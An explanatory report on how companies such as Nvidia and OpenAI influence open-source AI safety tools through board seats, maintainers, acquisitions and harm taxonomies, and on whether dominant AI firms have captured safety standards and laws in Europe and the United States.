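A company that pays for a shared tool can influence it even if anyone may copy the code. It can buy a seat on the board that controls the money, employ the people who write the code, decide what gets built, or own the business that distributes it. It can also influence developers it has no dealings with, because people who install a safety classifier usually keep its maker's definitions of harm. Nvidia profits from open-weight models and OpenAI earns most of its money from closed ones, but both have gained influence in some of these ways.

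### What a board seat buys

Many large open-source projects belong to a foundation, and companies that pay its fees often get a vote on its governing board. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body for software used by AI agents, charges $350,000 for Platinum membership. Each of its eight Platinum members has a guaranteed board seat and influence over the budget and the approval of new technical projects. Nonprofits, universities and governments can join for free but get no vote.

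The Linux Foundation's *OSERA Directed Fund Participation Agreement* shows how such voting can work. OSERA, whose charter took effect on 8 July 2026, pays for repairs to open-source software that the financial industry depends on. It is a directed fund, meaning the Linux Foundation holds the money and a board of paying members decides how to spend it.

| OSERA membership | Yearly fee | Votes on the governing board |
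|---|---|---|
| Premier | $100,000 | One each |
| General | $15,000 to $90,000, depending on number of employees | One for every five members, with a minimum of one and a maximum of three |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, open-source projects and government bodies) | None | None |

Suppose twelve Premier members and thirty small companies join. The Premier members have twelve votes and pay $100,000 a year for each. The small companies share three votes and together pay $450,000 a year, or $150,000 per vote. The board, not the small companies, picks their representatives from the nominees. A company with at least 5,000 employees would pay $90,000 a year as a General member, so getting its own seat costs only $10,000 more.

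The charter also limits what one company can do. A company and the businesses it controls can appoint only one board member between them, so buying other members wouldn't give it extra votes. The board can exclude a competitor only for reasons it applies to everyone. The Linux Foundation has the final say over spending and must approve any change to the charter. In the example, no single company could redirect the fund, but the Premier members together could outvote everyone else.

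Some foundations separate control of money from control of technical work. At OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security body, Premier membership costs $270,000, or $250,000 for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. OpenSSF's *Organizational Structure Overview* makes the governing board responsible for the budget and legal matters, and a technical advisory council responsible for the success of the technical projects. Anyone can work on those projects, according to OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023).

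The founders of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anyone may contribute code, but sponsors also have influence through their representation on the governing board and the technical steering committee.

Even when a technical council makes its decisions independently of the board that controls funding, an excellent project it backs can fail because the board won't pay anyone to maintain it.

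### Who writes the code, and what they work on

Maintainers decide whether to accept proposed changes to a shared tool. A company that employs most of them has power over the tool even if it never tells them to reject anything. They will probably fix the faults that affect their employer first, and a rival's proposal may wait for months because nobody is assigned to review it.

The computer scientist Leon Derczynski started the scanner garak. He later joined Nvidia, and the code moved to Nvidia's GitHub account. Nvidia gained influence over a widely used safety tool by hiring its creator. The tool also benefited, because a paid team can keep up with new attacks better than one researcher in his spare time.

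Giving a project to a foundation doesn't necessarily change who pays the programmers. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch, one of the main tools for building AI models, to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. Other companies joined the board, but Meta's engineers kept writing much of the code.

Developers can check whether an open-source project depends on one company, because these projects publish a record of who wrote and accepted each change. If eight of ten active maintainers work for one company, the project could stall when that company changes its plans. Some people use private email addresses, so the record doesn't always show where they work.

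A company can also shape a project by what it brings to it. A finished tool saves the other members a lot of work, but it also settles many design questions before they have discussed them. The Open Secure AI Alliance wants to build a shared set of defences for AI agents, and much of the early material came from its members' own work. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists some of it:

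- Hewlett Packard Enterprise offered its work on SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let programs prove their identity to each other.
- Hugging Face offered Safetensors, a file format for model weights.
- Microsoft offered MDASH, which coordinates several AI agents to find software bugs and show that attackers could exploit them.
- IBM and Red Hat offered work from Lightwell, their repair service for open-source packages.

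Nvidia added NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit, to the collection, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). In August, Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* also presented garak as part of the collection, along with the identity company Okta's work on how agents get access to other software.

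These tools are useful to a company that runs agents on its own servers, but none would give a small team a filter that works in Igbo or an open classifier for new child-abuse images. That filter and classifier are missing because the Alliance's members, like ROOST's corporate donors, mostly contribute what they have already built for themselves, so no member had to vote against them.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

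Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists 37 founding members, including IBM, Cisco, Siemens and the Linux Foundation, while Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reports 27. By October, the Alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, according to Tech.eu.

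The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that a secure agent needs both a secure model and software that checks the agent's identity and permissions, blocks forbidden actions, and isolates the agent or reverses its changes when something goes wrong. The Alliance wants all this software to be as open to inspection as the model.

The Alliance also has political aims. According to Engadget, it wants regulators to see open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes blanket restrictions on the most capable ones. Its website invites members to help shape guidance for policymakers. These aims suit Nvidia's chip business, just as restrictions on open models would suit companies that sell closed ones.

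OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not join the alliance. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* attributes Anthropic's absence to Dario Amodei's concern that people could turn open-weight models into weapons. That concern can't easily explain the other three absences, because OpenAI and Google signed the July letter in favour of open weights, and all three companies have released open-weight models. Google might have stayed out because it makes chips that compete with Nvidia's, but that is a guess.

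Anthropic, Google and OpenAI haven't joined the Alliance, though they helped pay for the Linux Foundation's security grants in March. If they stay out, the Alliance's tools will mainly reflect the needs of the companies that joined, and developers may have to choose between its methods and those of another group.

Critics objected to Nvidia's role from the start. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the group, and asked why Nvidia hadn't begun with a neutral host. Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, had called for one soon after the launch. The Linux Foundation took over as host on 2 September. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* raised a broader issue that the change of host doesn't resolve: the industry is trying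 to define safe AI use from within.

The move should make it harder for Nvidia to close or redirect the Alliance alone. How much harder depends on the rules, but the Alliance's home page doesn't give membership classes, fees, voting rights or a procedure for technical decisions. Terms vary between Linux Foundation projects, so OSERA's charter is only a rough guide. Under OSERA's rules, if every founding company took a Premier seat, Nvidia would have about one vote in 35, with IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sharing one. That would give Nvidia little formal power, but it would still have influence through the tools it contributed and the staff it can spare, some of whom helped draft SAFE.

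Nvidia answered its critics in October at the Open Source Summit in Prague. When asked whether the Alliance was only a symbolic gesture, Mark Weatherford said its success would depend on the participants and pointed to how many there were. When asked about OpenAI, he mentioned the queue of companies waiting for approval but didn't say whether OpenAI had applied, so his answer doesn't explain its absence.

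The number of members is weak evidence, because a company can join for the publicity and contribute nothing. Stronger evidence would be companies other than Nvidia writing a large share of the code, or the Alliance choosing a competitor's design over one of Nvidia's.

### Four organisations compared

| | Seats | Technical decisions | Terms for the tools | Safeguards against conflicts of interest |
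|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Not given on its home page | Members draft proposals and invite public comments | Promises open tools but names no standard licence | Linux Foundation hosts the group and vets applicants |
| OpenSSF | Premier members pay for board seats | Technical advisory council and open project groups | Open-source licences, which vary by project | Board handles money; council oversees technical work |
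| ROOST | Not for sale; two of ten directors worked for founding companies in June 2026 | Staff, with advice from a committee that includes company engineers | Open-source licences for Osprey and Coop | Treats contributors as individuals, whoever employs them |
| MLCommons | Companies join as paying members | Working groups that include staff of companies it grades | Software under Apache 2.0; official prompts secret | Bans tuning models to the test; authorised auditors can see the jailbreak evidence |

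Companies can buy a formal vote most directly at OpenSSF, by paying for a seat. But a company with a seat would still have trouble slipping a bad change into a security tool, because outsiders can read the code and join the discussion. Outsiders can't read the official questions at MLCommons, so the people who write them and score the answers matter more. When MLCommons launched its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024, the organization's president was Peter Mattson, an engineer at Google, whose models the benchmark could grade.

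ROOST's rule about individuals works well when people change jobs, but it does less when an engineer has to judge a proposal that competes with her employer's product. In such cases, committee members need to declare their interests and stay out of the decision.

### How one list of harms spread

A company can have its widest influence on open-source developers without a seat on any board. In April 2024 MLCommons published an early version of its safety benchmark that listed thirteen kinds of hazard. That month Meta released Llama Guard 2, which used eleven of them. Meta left out elections and defamation because a classifier needs current facts to judge such claims. Llama Guard 3, released in July, used all thirteen, and its main version added a fourteenth for the abuse of code interpreters, tools that let a chatbot run programs.

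Other developers then built on Meta's version. The multilingual classifier PolyGuard uses the same fourteen categories. Cloudflare, which runs networks for many websites, built a moderation service on Llama Guard in 2025. Its customers can choose whether to block, flag or ignore each category, and may not know that the list began at MLCommons.

If a tenants' charity filters its chatbot with Llama Guard and also uses Llama Guard to score the chatbot on MLCommons' demo test, the filter and the scorer will have the same blind spots. The charity might get an excellent result because neither one can recognise a particular harm.

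Llama Guard's "specialized advice" category, which covers financial, medical and legal advice, causes the charity more immediate trouble. The chatbot exists to give legal advice about eviction, so the filter may flag a correct answer about how long a tenant has to respond to a notice. The charity can ignore these flags, since Llama Guard names the category of each one. Adding a category for wrong advice about notice periods is much harder, because the charity would have to retrain the classifier.

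Meta started from a list of harms that many organisations had worked on, rather than simply imposing its own definition. A common list avoids some of the relabelling that the Columbia Convening had complained about. The list spread largely because Llama Guard was free and available early. Once other tools depend on a list, correcting it takes a long time. AILuminate now has twelve categories, which no longer include elections, but every downloaded copy of Llama Guard 3 still has that category.

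Classifiers such as Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard weaken this kind of influence because developers write the policy themselves. But a busy team may copy the example policy from the instructions and end up using the maker's definitions anyway.

### Buying a tool or the site that hosts it

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, a start-up whose open-source software tests prompts and agents for mistakes and security weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. The two companies said the open-source project would continue.

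Promptfoo's users can test models from many providers, including competitors of OpenAI, which owns Promptfoo. OpenAI can decide which attacks the developers add first, which models the software supports best and which model grades the answers by default. It could make its own products look better through many small choices, each with a reasonable technical explanation. Promptfoo already used an OpenAI model as its default grader before the purchase, so that default alone wouldn't be evidence of interference. Because the code is public, competitors can watch for changes and run the same test with a different grader.

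Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is much larger. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026 and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. Developers download Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and a huge number of other models and data sets from the site. The site's owner can decide how its search ranks models, which models break its rules and which services cost money. The owner can also see which models are becoming popular before most competitors can.

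Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep its promise to leave Hugging Face's site open, because almost any popular model can increase demand for its chips. It would gain little by driving away Mistral or Meta. Companies that make rival chips have more to fear, because Hugging Face also maintains software that helps people run models on different kinds of hardware. Nvidia could damage those companies by assigning fewer engineers to that software, and its promise wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

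Earlier acquisitions have affected customers differently. When Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub in 2018, it promised to run the site independently and keep it open to all developers. Microsoft's competitors still use GitHub. But when GitHub's chief executive announced in August 2025 that he was leaving, Microsoft didn't replace him and brought GitHub more closely under its AI division. Discord fared much worse when Twitter bought its supplier Smyte. Hugging Face looks more like GitHub than Smyte, since it would lose most of its value if other companies left.

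The purchase would also reduce the number of independent members in the Alliance, since Nvidia and Hugging Face both belong to it. Under a charter like OSERA's, the two could appoint only one board member between them once Nvidia owned more than half of Hugging Face, though both could still send engineers to working groups.

### What a fork can save

Open-source developers have some protection against a bad owner because they can start a fork, a copy that they develop independently. Promptfoo's code, for example, has the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI could put stricter terms on future versions, but people could keep using and improving the versions they already had.

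Owners have reason to take the threat of a fork seriously. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, replaced its open-source licence with more restrictive terms. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. In May 2025 Redis began offering an open-source licence again. Losing users and developers to a fork was a strong reason to do so, though the company may have had others.

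Valkey started quickly because large companies paid experienced Redis developers to work on it. Safety tools also depend on things that copying the code doesn't provide.

| | What people can copy | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | The code | The paid developers, the name and the company's servers |
| AILuminate | The testing software and 1,200 demo prompts | The 12,000 official prompts, the private scorer and the right to publish official grades |
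| Llama Guard | The weights, on Meta's terms | Meta's training examples and the computing power for a new version |
| Hugging Face | Its open-source libraries and many of the models it hosts | The website's own software, its users' accounts and its storage |

Staff are usually the biggest expense. A fork with three full-time maintainers, the number Arcadia Impact wanted for Inspect Evals, would cost $600,000 a year for maintenance alone if each were paid $200,000. A group of companies could pay that, but a few charities probably couldn't. If two versions survive, both teams have to fix many of the same faults, and people who use the weaker version may wait longer for a security patch.

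Data can be harder to replace than staff. A fork of a classifier works as well as the original at first, but it needs new examples to keep up with new slang and new ways of hiding harmful requests. The original company may be collecting those examples from millions of users. A fork also starts without the trust people have in a familiar name. OSERA's charter requires the Linux Foundation or its affiliate to own the project's trademarks, so a company that falls out with the other members can't take the name with it.

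Some open-source programs also rely on a company's computers. Promptfoo, for example, has by default sent part of the work of writing attacks to the company's servers. Someone who forks the program can change that setting, but then has to provide another model and pay to run it.

The tenants' charity can best protect itself by saving copies of its classifier, the licence, the software that runs it and its own test messages, which is much less work than a fork. If Hugging Face removed the classifier, the chatbot's filter would keep working. The charity could then use the test messages to compare replacements before it switched.

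## Have dominant firms captured the setting of safety standards?

A company's influence over government rules matters more than its influence over a shared tool, because a developer who dislikes how Nvidia or OpenAI runs a tool can switch to another but cannot opt out of a law. AI companies have helped to write European technical standards, backed American state bills and signed an accord with President Trump. Critics call this regulatory capture, and they accuse both companies that sell closed models and companies that profit from open ones.

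### What capture means

The idea goes back to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, so an established industry would rather have the government keep them out. For example, the American airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

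Stigler's main case was trucking, which threatened the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks, and where more roads had a good surface. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Road quality is also a legitimate public reason for a weight limit, so Stigler's figures don't show that industry pressure alone set the limits.

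Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. An assessment in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, starting with his claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule".

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. Under this definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately turns the rules or their application away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so consistently or repeatedly. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show that a rule serves the firms, departs from the public interest, and resulted from the firms' influence.

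Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when a rule does less good than it could but still leaves the public better off, and strong when the public would be better off without the rule. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. If an AI safety rule is weakly captured, scrapping it would make people less safe, so the remedy is to improve it.

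The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in the laws a legislature has passed, then checking whether industry has shifted policy away from what those laws were meant to do. This approach works better in Europe, where the AI Act names health, safety and fundamental rights as its aims, than in the United States, which has no comparable federal law.

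### Signs that prove less than they seem to

AI has many of the features that make capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid change, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Officials who realise they lack expertise go to the people who have it, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the answer. But their advice may still be correct. If a Google engineer explains that a proposed test can't measure what lawmakers want it to, ignoring her would produce a worse rule.

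Lobbying shows only that a company tried to get something. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it records only a forecast by a lawyer with a stake in the outcome, not anything the commission did.

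A company's support for a rule is also ambiguous evidence of capture. Once large American textile firms had met the safety standard for cotton dust, they stopped asking the government to change it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the standard as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard might have survived because the public liked it, or because American institutions make any law hard to change.

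A rule that favours large firms may still be worth adopting. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs so much that big companies cope far better than small ones, yet few people would want to go back to untested drugs. The banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, and their costs led many small banks to leave the business. Neither example shows that large firms wrote the rules to hurt small ones.

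### What policy experts observed

The most careful study of capture in American AI policy is Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and other civil society groups, including four based in Europe. They did not invite anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and picked out the ones that mattered most for AI.

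| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes persuading officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and publishing a voluntary safety policy that later becomes the model for a law. One former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them nothing and force competitors to catch up.

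Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. When describing how it might happen, most worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One argued that developers had no market to protect yet because they hadn't made their products commercially successful. The other thought regulation hardly mattered as a barrier to entry when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

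Both arguments are weaker now. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, so it has a market to protect. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that Kimi K3 came close to the American models at a fraction of the cost. If a newcomer can get near the frontier cheaply, a costly rule could do more to keep it out.

The counts in the table partly reflect what Wei and colleagues chose to include, because interviewees picked from a prepared list. They measure how often experts thought a method important, but not whether it changed a rule. Still, most of these experts, who follow lobbying professionally, did not call American policy captured when they had the chance.

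In a 2026 study, researchers at four universities examined news articles published around large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The researchers compare AI companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* also points to political donations and to officials who own shares in the companies they regulate. News coverage is useful for finding examples of such behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how common or effective the behaviour is, because journalists seldom report on unsuccessful lobbying.

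### The committee that writes Europe's AI standards

Europe offers a firmer test of capture because companies there help write standards with legal force. The AI Act sets requirements for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, including risk management and human oversight. It leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and approves. The law presumes that a company following an approved standard complies with the matching part of the Act.

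Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, gave the job to a joint committee called JTC 21. They don't publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who took part. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) reports finding 143.

| Employer | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
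| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the members found. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the search missed at least 57. If the committee had exactly 200 members, their share would be between 39%, if none of the missing members worked for a company or consultancy, and 68%, if all of them did. Consultants have a reason to mention their membership online, since it can attract clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason for bias in who mentions the committee.

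The 55% also includes people from very different businesses. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, including the medical-equipment maker Philips. The search found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, for a total of at least 15 people, or about a tenth of the sample. A hospital supplier that buys AI from Microsoft may well want the standards to put more of the compliance work on Microsoft.

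But headcounts can understate a large company's influence, because national standards bodies cast the votes and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to support similar views, and said they all turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. An anonymous official on one national committee said at most five people actually wrote the text. These accounts are specific and consistent with each other, but outsiders can't check them because the standards bodies keep participants' identities confidential.

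In a January 2025 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, responding to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two statements could both be true if membership had changed, or if the "independents" included people whom Corporate Europe Observatory had counted as consultants. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that the public can't access.

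Some of the Commission's other evidence is easier to verify. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group for risk and quality management standards, and the European trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU pays both, along with consumer and environmental groups, to take part in standards work. The Commission also rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and leave the committee short of technical knowledge. That is a fair reason not to ban these people from the committee, but it is a weak reason not to require members to disclose who pays them.

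### One fight and its outcome

The best evidence about capture in JTC 21 comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage their AI. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. Companies that already followed it would then have had little more to do.

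The international standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh people's rights against its own profit and opportunities. The AI Act is about risks to the people affected. JTC 21 decided to review the standard line by line and keep only what fitted the Act, and the Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable for this part of the Act. On this point, companies tried and failed to get a rule that served them and departed from the law's purpose.

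The firms may still have gained time. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised the same suspicion about standards bodies. The delay could also be innocent, because nobody had written product standards for fundamental rights before. *Standardised bias?* describes the resulting dilemma: a standards body has little legitimacy to settle questions of value itself, but people with opposing interests may never agree on them.

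The committee's standards have been slow to gain legal effect. In March 2025 it had published 11 standards and had 32 in progress, according to Lund University's *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (2025). That autumn the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's work adopted two decisions to support the harmonised standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. In October a draft on quality management became the first of these standards to go out for public comment. But in February 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had not yet approved any standard for the AI Act, so none of them gave companies the legal presumption. It was considering guidance to fill the gap.

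In a May 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for clarifying its role, while the inquiry remained open. Until the Commission approves finished texts, critics can show heavy corporate participation and at least one attempt to weaken a standard, but they can't show that companies captured the result.

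The separate code of practice for large AI models has drawn a similar complaint. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, covered a report by Corporate Europe Observatory alleging that companies had structural advantages in the drafting. Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the independent experts who chaired the work, and other groups did not. Meta still refused to sign the finished code in July 2025.

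### Four American measures

OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits only of large developers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each measure involves outsiders checking AI companies, but the costs fall on different parties.

| Measure | What it involves | Who bears the direct cost | Open-weight developers |
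|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies, approved by the state, certify AI models | Developers that seek certification | May apply, but can't control altered copies |
| AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct | Auditors and the state | Affected only if they use an auditor |
| SB 315 | Audits of large developers | Large developers | Small ones escape the audit duty |
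| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The six signatories | No duty unless they sign |

SB 813 would have given certified developers extra protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, campaigned for it. Such protection is valuable to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a lot of money and many users who might sue. Certification could also benefit the public if certifiers set demanding tests that courts and legislators couldn't write themselves. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

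Certification would suit closed models better than open-weight ones. A company that runs its own model can promise that customers get the version the certifier tested. Mistral could have a set of weights certified, but not the thousands of versions that other people might make from them. If hospitals and schools then bought only certified products, a developer who had altered an open-weight model would need a separate certificate to sell to them. Whether this counts against SB 813 depends on the risk. Retraining can remove a model's safeguards, which is a good reason not to extend the original certificate to every version.

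AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is harder to describe as favoring dominant firms. Its public register of auditors makes it easier for anyone to find an auditor and complain about a bad one. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from credible auditors because a clean report is worth more when people trust it, but their customers benefit too.

Stigler expected established firms to seek rules that burden newcomers, but SB 315 places the audit duty on the established firms. The exemption protects most developers who build on open-weight models, including the tenants' charity. But a developer that counts as large must pay for audits whether it sells access to its model or gives the weights away, and if it gives them away, it has less income from the model to cover the audits.

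The legislators' names on all three bills don't show who suggested a particular clause. A trade association, a professor or a legislator's own staff could have written the sentence that sets a size threshold. Successive drafts, and the letters companies sent between drafts, would be much better evidence than a public endorsement. For example, if a strict duty disappeared after OpenAI objected to it, that would support a charge of capture far more than OpenAI's praise for the final text.

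The companies' influence over the White House accord is easy to see, since none of them had to sign. The Associated Press described the aim as self-policing, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. In 2024, most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared something similar, and one said that the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 had essentially set the agenda for regulation. But a weak promise is better than none if the alternative was no rule at all. The accord would be a case of capture if officials gave up a stronger, binding rule in return for it, and the signing ceremony alone doesn't show that they did.

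### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's answer

The best-known accusation comes from David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, who argues that Anthropic plays on fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks compared a new AI regulator to the DMV, the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He warned that models would wait for approval while China carried on without such limits.

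Critics can point to policies backed by Anthropic and Dario Amodei that would all hinder some of the company's competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that supporters of open models warn that treating distillation as theft could restrict even models developed independently.

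Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which he opposed, would protect American AI companies from competition.

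The exemptions make a large difference. Suppose an audit costs $1 million. That is about 0.0015% of yearly revenue for a company with Anthropic's $65 billion, but 20% for a start-up with $5 million. Sacks would be right that the rule favours Anthropic if the start-up had to pay for the audit, but with an exemption it pays nothing.

But an exemption for small firms doesn't help a company that is trying to catch up with Anthropic, and it doesn't remove the difference between open and closed models. If a government test finds that two equally capable models, one closed and one open, both give useful help with a biological weapon, the maker of the closed model can add a filter, watch for suspicious accounts and pass a second test within weeks. The maker of the open model has to change the weights so that nobody can restore the dangerous ability, which researchers don't yet know how to do reliably.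 The same requirement could therefore keep the open model off the market permanently.

Sacks can call that entrenchment and Amodei can call it an accurate reflection of the danger, because they disagree about how dangerous the models are. Evidence about Anthropic's motives won't resolve that disagreement. If most open models pass the tests, their makers will lose little more than time and fees to mandatory testing. If the tests block models that turn out to be harmless, Sacks's case will be much stronger.

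Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the conflict between safety rules and competition, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety laws. But opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a leading model, so Peltzman's drug companies are a closer comparison. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also gives Sacks only partial support. It finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out competitors, and gives equal weight to the risk that professions such as law and medicine could use a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

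The American government also does not behave as if Anthropic controlled it. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute about military uses of its models, and export controls that summer kept its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A company can suffer such setbacks and still win a favourable law later, but the plan Sacks describes has not yet produced a federal rule.

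The two big closed laboratories have endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic backed one that required independent tests every six months, public reports and penalties that the attorney general could seek in court. A few weeks later OpenAI backed a version without these provisions. Both companies would have to obey whichever version passed. OpenAI's choice is consistent with the worry about weak rules, and Anthropic's with either sincere concern or Sacks's theory.

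### Companies that gain from open models

The companies that oppose restrictions on open models have just as much at stake. Almost every new model helps Nvidia sell chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* explains. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, so when the tenants' charity runs a free model on one of their servers, they earn money even if the model's maker earns nothing. Free models also push down the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves customers with more to spend on computing.

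Companies' business interests only roughly predict their positions. Google and OpenAI sell closed models, but both signed the July letter in favour of open weights, though not at first. The sellers of chips and computing also have financial interests on both sides. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic. A rule that hurt open models would cost these companies some sales but might raise the value of their investments.

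Chip exports divide them more sharply. Nvidia loses sales if the government adopts the controls that Amodei wants, whatever happens to open models.

Industry can capture policy by keeping rules weak as well as by making them strict. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a push to weaken the EU's AI Act through a very broad exemption for open-source models. Two others independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Another pointed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Mistral, which announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. Wei and colleagues also question how sincere companies are when they accuse others of capture in ways that serve their own interests, citing Andreessen Horowitz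 and Hugging Face's chief executive among their examples.

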